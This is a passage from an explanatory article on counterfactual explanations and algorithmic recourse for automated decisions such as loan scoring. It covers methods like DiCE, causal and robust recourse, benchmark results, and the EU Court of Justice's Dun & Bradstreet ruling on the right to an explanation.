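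This distance, a weighted L1 norm (Manhattan distance), tends to concentrate the change in a few features. Squaring the raw changes before adding them spreads the change across more features. The closest solution for the applicant would then be about 830 more in income, 1,240 less in debt and 1.7 more years at her address, which is harder to explain and act on.

However, the concentration goes too far with a formula as simple as the lender's. A change of one MAD is worth 16 points for income, 15 for debt and 12 for years at an address, so closing any gap takes the smallest change, measured in MADs, if only income changes. Every refused applicant would therefore get an explanation about income, including a man with an income of 60,000, debts of 40,000 and one year at his address. An American notice that compared him with the average applicant would list debt first.

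### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on two small neural networks. One predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and their race, coded 0 for White and 1 for Black. Fairness researchers use these data because models trained on them are biased against Black students. Even this small network had 941 weights. A predicted score of 0 was average, and the search looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would produce that score.

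In the first attempt, the researchers used squared, unweighted distances and let the search change race freely, so it set race to meaningless values such as 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept whichever result was closer. This made the race values valid, but it gave absurd grades, such as a GPA of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, because the unweighted distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change on the exam.

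Weighting by the MAD solved this. GPA stayed the same for all five students whose results the paper reports.

| Student | Race | GPA | LSAT | Predicted score | Change needed for a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | LSAT 33.5 and race White |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | LSAT 35.8 and race White |
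| 5 | White | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | LSAT 34.9 |

For both Black students, the closest counterfactual included changing their race to White, so their predictions depended on race. The original data are further evidence of this, because student 3 had a higher GPA and exam score than student 5 but a lower predicted score.

The White students' counterfactuals leave race unchanged, although the same network scored these students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that while a counterfactual that changes race shows that race mattered, one that leaves it unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. To find systematic bias, they recommend statistical analysis of many decisions.

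Race also causes a problem in the distance formula, which divides by each variable's MAD. As Russell later noted, the MAD is zero for a variable with only two values. He used a multiple of the standard deviation for such variables instead.

The other network estimated the risk of diabetes, from 0 to 1, for women of Pima heritage, using eight variables such as age and body mass index. The search looked for changes that would bring a woman's score to 0.5. For one woman, it found an insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a test, and for another, 169.5. For a third, it found a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three counterfactuals gave a score of 0.51, so here too the search came close to its target without matching it exactly.

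These results are easy to read but are not medical advice. The method treats the variables as independent, as if a woman's insulin could change while her glucose and weight stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption for checking data, since an error in one entry need not affect the others. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need a model of cause and effect.

Researchers already used much the same search to fool image classifiers. A change too small for people to notice can make a network assign a completely different label. The altered image is mathematically a counterfactual, but it explains little because it lies slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered case has to be possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for images.

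### From a changed number to a changed life

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine the assumptions that such explanations depend on to be useful. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Someone who needs a higher income might change jobs, but if the model also counts length of employment, the new job counts against her and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a pay rise instead, her length of employment grows too, and she may need less income than the counterfactual named. Similarly, if the loan applicant moves to a cheaper flat and saves enough to pay off 4,000 of debt, her years at the address go back to zero, and she scores 36 instead of 40.

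The MAD does not measure how hard a change is. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000, though neither figure reflects the effort involved. Because incomes vary widely, a rise in income looks small on this scale, but few people can raise their income at will. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure the money, time and effort a change takes. These differ between people, however, and to estimate them the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give her useful choices.

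They also question whether models behave as simply as a counterfactual suggests. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and raising a favourable figure further may not always help. In *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and colleagues (2018) themselves give the example of a lender who tells someone that £35,000 would have been enough, but would refuse her above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket. Lenders also set interest rates, so approved loans can differ in cost. A counterfactual might lead an applicant to an expensive loan without her learning that a different change would have earned her a cheap one.

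Most of these objections concern counterfactuals as advice. Someone who wants to contest a decision only needs the statement to be true of the model that made it. But the lender's freedom to choose the explanation also affects people contesting decisions. A lender could keep race or postcode out of nearly all its counterfactuals by using a distance measure that counts changes to them as large, and each counterfactual would still be true. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, which would oblige lenders to act in the applicant's interest when they explain a decision.

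### Offering several counterfactuals

If many counterfactuals are correct, the lender can offer more than one and let the applicant choose. Wachter and colleagues recommended this, and proposed running the search from different starting points and keeping the different solutions it finds. Russell showed that this search method fails for models like the loan formula, where the total has only one minimum and every starting point leads to it. He proposed finding one counterfactual, prohibiting the change it makes, and searching again. The loan applicant would first get a counterfactual that changes income, then one that changes debt, then one that changes years.

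Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a tool called DiCE that searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It adds up the average failure to reach the target and the average distance from the applicant, then subtracts a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a table K whose entries are

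K_ij = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂². If they are identical, their distance is 0, K₁₂ is 1 and the reward is 0. In the loan example, "income +6" and "income +7" are 0.125 apart on the MAD-weighted scale, for a reward of 0.21. "Income +6" and "debt −4" are 1.55 apart, for a reward of 0.85. (DiCE averages over features instead of adding them up, which makes the numbers smaller but keeps them in the same order.)

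The researchers tested DiCE on four datasets, with 500 people from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals changed the model's output, even when the researchers asked for ten per person. On a set of loan records, the counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler methods. They were also further from the person's actual data, since a set cannot be both as varied and as close as possible.

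Some counterfactuals were useless as advice. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, whom the model predicted would earn no more than $50,000, one of the four suggestions was to be a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. On the same dataset, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed someone's education were impossible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. DiCE lets users hold constant the features that cannot change, and the researchers propose filtering out impossible combinations afterwards.

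Filters that keep only counterfactuals about changeable features can remove valuable evidence. In a dataset about reoffending, the model predicted that a Black woman over 45 with ten earlier offences would offend again. One of her counterfactuals changed only her race, to White. Such a filter would have deleted it because she cannot change her race, but her lawyer could use it as evidence.

Several counterfactuals can also reveal the model. If the loan applicant guesses that the lender adds up weighted inputs, she can work out its rule from the three alternatives. Adding 6,000 of income, removing 4,000 of debt and adding three years all raise her score by the same amount, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 to −3 to 4. She can then calculate the threshold because she would just pass with an income of 36,000. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist for this reason. Wachter and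 colleagues had assumed "reasonable limitations" on the number of counterfactuals, which protects the model but lets the lender choose which ones the applicant sees.

### What an auditor can learn, and which properties conflict

Three counterfactuals reveal the loan formula only because it is so simple. With a neural network, each one gives an auditor a single point on the far side of the decision boundary. Mothilal and colleagues tested how well a few such points predict a model's output. They invented people similar to the original person and predicted the output for each by checking whether that person was closer to a counterfactual or to the original. On the income data, four counterfactuals gave an F1 score of 0.44 for the invented people closest to the original, while LIME scored 0.19. (F1 combines the share of predicted favourable outcomes that were right with the share of actual favourable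 outcomes that the method found, and a perfect score is 1.) Counterfactuals predicted better than LIME but still poorly, and the test covered only the area around one person.

An auditor with access to the system could request counterfactuals for thousands of people and count how often they change a person's race in each group. Wachter and colleagues proposed interfaces for such requests. The auditor would then rely on statistics about many decisions, and would still need to know which distance measure the lender used.

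Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, examine whether a better method could avoid these compromises. They define nine properties that a method might have and prove that seven combinations are impossible. Five of the properties bear on the loan example:

- Success: everyone gets at least one explanation.
- Novelty: the explanation names only values that the person does not already have.
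- Weak validity: the named values would change this person's outcome if everything else stayed the same.
- Strong validity: anyone with the named values gets a different outcome from hers, whatever the rest of their data.
- Equivalence: everyone with the same decision gets the same explanations.

A method can combine success, novelty and weak validity. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method with all three amounts to ranking the possible changes and returning those at the top. The MAD-weighted distance produces one such ranking, and other distance-based methods produce others. A lender that used a different formula would still be choosing a ranking, which would determine which counterfactual the applicant gets.

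No method can guarantee success, novelty and strong validity together. An income of 36,000 would get this applicant her loan, but it would not be enough for someone with larger debts. If debts never exceed 30,000, an income of 65,000 would be enough for anyone, since 130 − 90 = 40. The lender could therefore guarantee her the loan at that income, whatever happens to her debts and address, but she would need 35,000 more income instead of 6,000. For some models and some people, no such guarantee exists.

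Success and novelty also conflict with equivalence if explanations cannot be empty. "An income of 36,000" is new for this applicant, but another refused applicant may already earn that much but have heavier debts. The lender cannot give both the same advice and also name only what each lacks.

An auditor, who wants general rules instead of personal advice, can give up novelty and have success, equivalence and strong validity together. The result is a set of rules such as "the lender refuses nobody with an income of 65,000". There may be a great many rules. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, which has only nine possible cases, a single decision has eight rules. Checking a rule is also hard, because in the worst case the auditor may have to go through every possible applicant. Checking that a counterfactual would change one person's outcome takes only one run of the model, but proving that no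 smaller change would have been enough is also hard.

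## Testing whether applicants can act on a counterfactual

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice, because acting on it may make something else on the applicant's file worse, or the lender may change its model before she applies again. Researchers call a course of action that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one "recourse", and have published many methods for computing it.

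The methods are hard to compare because they are designed for different goals, such as recommending few changes or giving advice that stays valid over time. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 of them under the same conditions.

### What the benchmark found

The 27 methods include DiCE and the search from the 2017 proposal. Ahmed and colleagues used four main datasets: census records to predict high incomes, criminal records to predict reoffending, Boston house prices, and records of borrowers, some of whom had defaulted. They trained four types of model: a linear formula, a small neural network, a random forest (which combines 100 decision trees), and a Bayesian neural network (which averages the predictions of up to 20 versions of the network). Not every method works with every model, so about 200 combinations remained.

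For each combination, the researchers took up to 50 people with an unfavourable prediction and measured the advice in several ways:

- Validity is the share of people whose altered data get the favourable outcome.
- Cost is the distance between the original and the altered data. The researchers also counted how many inputs changed.
- Plausibility is the distance from the altered data to the five most similar real records. A smaller distance means a more realistic person.
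- Running time is how long the method takes for the whole group.

A separate robustness test checked whether the advice still worked on a second model. The table gives results for five of the methods on the borrower data, using the neural network.

| Method | Validity | Inputs changed (of 20) | Distance from the person | Distance from real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
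| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ProPlace | 100% | 6.2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 |

No method is best on every measure. The 2017 search produces the counterfactuals closest to the person's original data, but finds no valid one for three people in ten. CoGS usually changes only one input, and ProPlace produces the most realistic profiles. ROAR, which is designed to give advice that remains valid when the model changes, alters all 20 inputs. These apparently include sex and age group, although Ahmed and colleagues classed both as fixed.

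The type of model matters as much as the method. With the linear formula, the 2017 search succeeded for everyone in the borrower data. On the reoffending data, the validity of a method called LARR fell from 100% with the linear formula to zero with the neural network. Some methods were also too slow to easily answer applicants on a lender's website. On the borrower data, DiCE took nearly six minutes for the group with the neural network, and a method for random forests took more than eleven hours.

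Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether they could reproduce the methods' published results. They could compare figures for 15 methods, and 517 of the 725 figures (71%) came within 15% of the published value. One method matched on all 32 of its figures and another on 57 of 132. Only three methods had every experimentally testable claim fully confirmed. Different hardware or software versions can change the results, so a mismatch does not prove that the original was wrong.

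The researchers had no directly comparable published figures for the remaining 12 methods, which include the 2017 search. They did not repeat that search's experiments on law students and diabetes patients, and confirmed only on an artificial example that weighting by the MAD steers the search away from a heavily penalized feature.

The benchmark counts a counterfactual as valid if the model accepts the edited row of data. Nobody in the experiment tried to make those changes in real life. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that distance is only a proxy for what people can do, and they leave causal methods to a later version.

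### When one change brings about another

A better-paid job in another town would reset the loan applicant's years at her address, just as moving to a cheaper flat would. With 6,000 more income she would again score only 36, and she would need 8,000 more to make up for the move.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) traces such failures to the assumption that a person can change one input while the others stay the same. The paper proves that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is certain to produce the input values it describes only if no other input depends on the ones that change. It therefore replaces altered inputs with interventions, in which an action sets an input to a new value and the effects spread to everything that depends on it.

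To predict those effects, the lender needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each feature depends on its causes. In one of their examples, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The usual counterfactuals would tell her to reach a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so

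balance = 0.3 × salary + u

where u stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out u from her present data: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to the value she would reach by acting, such as 85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Her balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Her new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The method searches for the easiest set of actions whose predicted consequences would result in approval by the lender's model. It counts only the difficulty of the actions themselves, so the extra savings that result from the raise don't add to it.

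The applicant who moves for a job is a harder case because a single action changes both her income and her address. Karimi and colleagues assume that each action sets one feature, and they leave actions like hers to later work. A lender could handle her case by adding the job to the causal model as a cause of both income and address.

They tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the standard method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, following the standard advice took on average 39% more effort when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

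These figures illustrate the method but do not test it independently. The researchers prove that if the causal equations are right, the lowest-effort intervention never takes more effort than following the counterfactual. They estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and nobody followed the advice to see whether the predicted consequences occurred. If an equation is wrong, the lower-effort advice may fail.

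### When the lender changes its model

Suppose instead that the applicant gets a raise of 6,000 in her present job and stays at her address. By the time she applies again, the lender has raised its threshold to 45, so she fails with a score of 40.

Robust recourse methods add a safety margin. ROAR, an early and influential one, assumes that the model's weights may shift by a limited amount and searches for a change the applicant can make that would work even under the worst such shift. If each weight in the loan formula could move against the applicant by 0.1, to 1.9, −3.1 and 3.9, she would need about 8,580 more income. To meet a threshold of 45 with the present weights, she would need 8,500 more. If she reaches either target and the lender changes nothing, she will have earned at least 2,500 more than she needed to get the loan.

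Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed for robustness. They computed advice for a neural network trained on the German credit records, then checked it on a second network trained on a related set, the South German credit records. Only LARR's advice worked on both networks for everyone. ROAR's advice worked on both for 68% of people, and advice from another method, PROBE, for 34%. But LARR is not a safe choice, because it found no valid advice for the neural network on the reoffending data.

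### Equally accurate models that disagree

Advice can also fail because of predictive multiplicity, the researchers' name for disagreement about a person among equally accurate models. Suppose the lender has a second model that is as accurate as the first:

score = 2 × income − 4 × debt + 2 × years at address, approved at 34 points

The applicant scores 14 on this model, so both models refuse her. If she earned 6,000 more, the first model would approve her, but the second would give her 26 and refuse her. If she paid off 5,000 of debt instead, both would approve her, with scores of 43 and 34. On the MAD-weighted scale, this change has a distance of 1.00, compared with 0.75 for the income counterfactual. Guarding against refusal by the second model therefore requires a larger change, and the advice shifts from earning more to paying off debt.

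Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for a single change that every model in a set will accept. The applicant has a budget, which limits the total size of the change. Among the altered applicants x′ within that budget, the method tries to minimise

the largest value of loss(h(x′)) over all models h in the set

The loss rises as a model's predicted chance of a favourable outcome falls, so the least favourable model determines the result. In each round, the method finds the best change for a weighted mix of the models, then gives more weight to the models that still predict a low chance of a favourable outcome after that change. It runs 200 rounds by default on most datasets.

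Jabbari tested the method on people whom at least half of the models rejected. In the German credit data, with 24 linear models and changes limited to two standard deviations, a change within this limit existed in 92.5% of cases when it had to satisfy only one of the models. For 64.4% of people, each of the 24 models could be satisfied by some change within the limit, though not necessarily the same one. A single change that satisfied all 24 existed for 57.2%, and Jabbari's method found one for 57.1%. With a limit of five standard deviations, it succeeded for 99.7%. On this dataset, most people can get advice that works for every model, but many would have to change considerably more.

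A larger budget does not always solve the problem. With five decision trees on the reoffending data, the method still failed for 21.5% of people at a budget of ten. Some models may have no approved region in common, in which case no change would satisfy them all.

The protection may also fail for models outside the set. On one collection of borrower records, Jabbari's method always worked for the 24 linear models it was given, but never for all of 50 further models of similar accuracy. A rival method, ElliCE, succeeded on those 50 models 99% of the time because it accounts for a region of similar models instead of a fixed list. On the German records, however, Jabbari's method did better than ElliCE even on unseen models. A lender would have to test the methods on its own data to know which to trust.

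### Being approved and being able to repay

The applicant could more easily borrow 4,000 from her brother and use it to pay off the debts that the lender can see. She would then score 40 and get the loan, but would owe as much as before.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's prediction, from improvement, a change in the fact it predicts. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops may get an infected visitor past the model, but she is still infected. Counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues both aim only at acceptance, so either can recommend cough drops.

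Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action a for which

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after a, given the person's data)

reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. For a loan, Y = 1 means that the person would in fact repay. Only actions that affect a cause of repayment can raise this probability, so the loan from the brother does not qualify.

An applicant who has improved still needs the lender's approval. König and colleagues prove that, if the lender's model remains accurate after people act, the chance of acceptance is at least

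(γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the predicted probability of repayment that the lender requires. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the chance is at least 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%.

The approaches were compared on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. On the three where people could game the model, counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse improved almost nobody. In one of these, a model predicted programming skill from facts such as a degree and from activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The acceptance-based methods recommended only polishing GitHub profiles, for example by submitting more code changes, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

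The improvement-focused advice takes far more effort to follow, but it is more likely to keep working when the model is replaced. The researchers trained new models on the same data, with similar accuracy. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the acceptance-based advice, but they accepted those who had followed the improvement-focused advice nearly as often as the original model did. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues concede is rarely available in practice.

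Their distinction complicates one remedy from the 2017 proposal, in which the lender promises to honour a counterfactual for a set period. König and colleagues point out that if the change does not improve the applicant's ability to repay, the promise commits the lender to a wrong decision. Without the promise, the applicant may make the recommended change and then find that the model is different. Gaming can cause this too. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes how gamed models lose accuracy, developers redesign them, and recommendations become "moving goalposts". The paper proposes designing the model and the advice together. A lender could also drop the inputs that are easy to game, but these may be among its best predictors.

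Advice on improvement does little to help someone contest a decision. If the Covid model marked people as risky because of their country of origin, a recommendation to get vaccinated would not reveal that. König and colleagues suggest also giving ordinary counterfactuals to people who want to contest a decision.

### Who can make the change, and at what cost

Some counterfactuals are impossible to act on because they require changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) measures how often counterfactuals obey simple rules, such as that age cannot fall. On a large set of US census records, the methods REVISE and VC-Net changed the prediction for every person, but only 37% and 35% of their counterfactuals obeyed the age rule. The paper's own method reached 91%. It penalises violations during training but does not forbid them, so some of its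 counterfactuals can still require people to become younger. Some of the comparisons are doubtful. For example, the paper gives DiCE only 8% on the age rule, but also reports that DiCE hardly ever changed numerical features such as age.

Other changes are possible in general but not for a particular person. For example, a carer may be unable to work longer hours. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated loan applicants who could change only some of four features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration). Their search used the true causal equations and was restricted to realistic profiles.

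| Features the applicant can change | Share with valid advice | Average cost of valid advice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

The average cost rises only moderately because it leaves out applicants for whom the search found nothing, so a lender that reported only this average would hide most of the problem. A faster method based on neural networks still found valid advice for 83.6% of applicants who could change only one feature, but only 25.8% of the resulting profiles were at least as likely as the applicant's original one.

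Budde and colleagues also let the simulated applicants rank the features by difficulty without ruling any out. Even when the search used these rankings, between 39% and 49% of applicants received a recommendation to change the feature they had ranked hardest to change. A lender therefore has to ask which changes are impossible for an applicant, as well as which she would prefer to avoid.

The effort needed to act on a counterfactual can also differ between groups. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) sets out several standards of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar advice, and group fairness requires groups such as men and women to have comparable chances of success and a comparable choice of options. These two standards can conflict, and a hybrid standard combines them. Suppose two loan applicants both have an income of 30,000 and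 debts of 12,000, but one has spent a year at her address and the other three years. The lender tells the first to raise her income by 6,000 and the second by 2,000. Both get the same kind of advice, but the first needs a raise three times as large. If one ethnic group moves house more often, its members will tend to need the larger raise.

Giving people a larger budget for change does not reliably narrow such gaps. In Jabbari's experiments with 24 linear models, doubling the budget reduced the difference in success rates between borrowers under 40 and older ones from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points. On the reoffending data, it widened the difference between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the confidence intervals are wide, so the direction of these changes is uncertain.

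Recourse can be harder for one group than another even if the model treats them identically. Budde and colleagues assigned a race to each simulated applicant at random, so that it had no connection with income, savings or the lender's decision. They then assumed that 90% of White applicants, but only 5% of the others, belonged to a privileged group that was more likely to be able to change income and savings. The rest were more likely to be able to change only the amount or duration of the loan. Under these assumptions, the difficulty of recourse differed by race, and because recourse was already harder for women in the simulation, non-White women were worst off. An auditor who assumed that everyone could change the same features would have found no racial gap. The researchers invented these profiles, so the result doesn't show how large any real gap is.

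## The Dun & Bradstreet judgment and the European right to an explanation

Case C-203/22 began with a phone contract worth ten euros a month. On 27 February 2025, the European Union's highest court confirmed in its judgment that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The court also suggested that a company might meet its duty to explain by stating how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

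### A score that did not match the refusal

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

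The agency had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency sent nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, and CK challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court.

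The Vienna court now had to work out exactly what the agency must hand over, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the bands within which different data receive the same value

For the loan applicant, this would mean her income, debts and years at her address, the scoring formula, and her 60, −36 and 4 points. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check what the agency told her.

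The agency had sent CK information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing, yet it had apparently assessed her as not creditworthy enough to pay ten euros a month. If so, the agency had explained a score that did not lead to the refusal, which was good reason to want a way to check its explanation. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when a company claims a trade secret.

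### What the Court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union started from the wording of the GDPR, which differs between languages. The Dutch text refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish stresses the information's importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result.

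The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right to an explanation. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so properly without understanding why the decision was made.

A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must enable the person to understand which of her data it used, however complex its system is.

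The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result, but it did not rule on each item in the expert's list. Such an explanation resembles a counterfactual, but the Court did not require one or say which variation the company should choose. A lender could tell the loan applicant only that she would have got the loan with 6,000 more income. She would not learn that her debts counted, although she must be able to understand which data the lender used. A safer explanation would name all three inputs and give a variation for each. American credit notices have the opposite weakness, because they can name the inputs without explaining their effects.

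A variation might have been useless to CK as advice. If her score depended on her date of birth, sex and address, she could change little except her address. But if she learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she would have grounds for a discrimination complaint, as did the Finnish applicant whom Svea Ekonomi refused.

The Court dealt separately with errors in the data. People can already use the opening words of Article 15(1) to obtain the personal data a company holds about them and check whether they are correct, so a European loan applicant can ask for the debt figure the lender used. If wrong data are grounds for reversing a decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, this right of access may help her more than the explanation does. CK can also use it to obtain the profile that led to her refusal. If that profile differed from the score she received,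 the agency must also explain the difference.

The Court held that if the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

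A court that holds the formula could also check whether the company's explanation matches it, which CK cannot do herself, but the judgment mentions giving a court the formula only so that it can weigh the competing interests. The duty to explain what the company "actually applied" forbids a false explanation, but the Court gave recipients no routine way to detect one. It also left the Vienna court to decide what the company had to send CK.

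### The dispute before the judgment

Lawyers' earlier disagreement centred on Recital 71 of the GDPR, which says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 contains most of the safeguards in that recital but omits this one, as *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (2021) points out.

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) summarises the two main positions. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR establishes a right to an explanation. Wachter and her co-authors replied that courts use recitals only to resolve ambiguities, and that the list of safeguards in Article 22 is not ambiguous. On their reading, people had at least a right to be told how a system works in general, but not necessarily the reasons for their own result.

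Others doubted the argument was worth having. Edwards and Veale warned of the "illusion of a legal right", and Bayamlıoğlu wanted to start from the right to contest decisions and ask what transparency that right requires. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reports both views and notes that there was no case law on the question yet.

National courts then began to favour the narrower reading. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes an Amsterdam appeal court ruling that a company need disclose only the weights its system gives to factors across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

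The Court of Justice found the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h), which it interpreted using recital 71, so the gap in Article 22 mattered less. Like Bayamlıoğlu, it treated the right to contest a decision as central. It also rejected the narrower reading, so the explanation has to cover the result as well as the mechanism. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a person is entitled to know how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her". Disclosing only general weights would probably no longer be enough.

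### Three rights with different triggers

The GDPR is now one of three EU laws that give people a right to an explanation. The second is the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers loans to consumers. Its Article 18(8) has applied since 20 November 2026, a year after the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The third is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which contains a further right in Article 86.

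| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
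| Who must explain | The controller, which decides why and how to process the data | The creditor | The deployer, which uses the AI system |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
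| Related rights in the same provisions | Human intervention, stating one's view, contesting the decision | Human intervention, stating one's view, requesting a review | None |

Annex III lists uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. Article 86 covers all of them except critical infrastructure.

Suppose a loan officer sees the applicant's score of 28, reads her file and refuses her. The lender can argue that the GDPR right does not apply because a person made the decision. This argument fails if the officer merely followed the score, since the Court held in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The argument is also irrelevant under the Consumer Credit Directive, whose right to an explanation applies whenever automated processing played a part. Job applicants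 have no equivalent directive, so a candidate rejected by a recruiter who carefully considered a tool's ranking may have to rely on Article 86.

The directive also places the duty to explain on the lender, whereas CK could demand an explanation from the agency that calculated her score. The lender must explain the assessment even if it bought the score from an agency and doesn't know the formula. Górski notes that when several companies share the work of building and running a system, each may not know how the rest of it works.

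Of the three provisions, only Article 86 explicitly requires "the main elements of the decision". If the lender refused everyone with less than two years at an address, whatever their score, that rule would clearly be a main element. A lender that read the directive narrowly might describe only how it calculated the score. But Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Once the applicant knows that years at an address counted, she can argue that they are not a financial or economic circumstance.

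Górski thinks that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because its third paragraph excludes cases where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. That reading seems too broad. Under that paragraph, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" other law does not provide the right, so it can still fill gaps. For example, a sole trader who borrows for her business is not a consumer, so consumer credit law does not give her the right, and the GDPR may not either if a loan officer makes the final decision.

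### The postponed rules for high-risk AI

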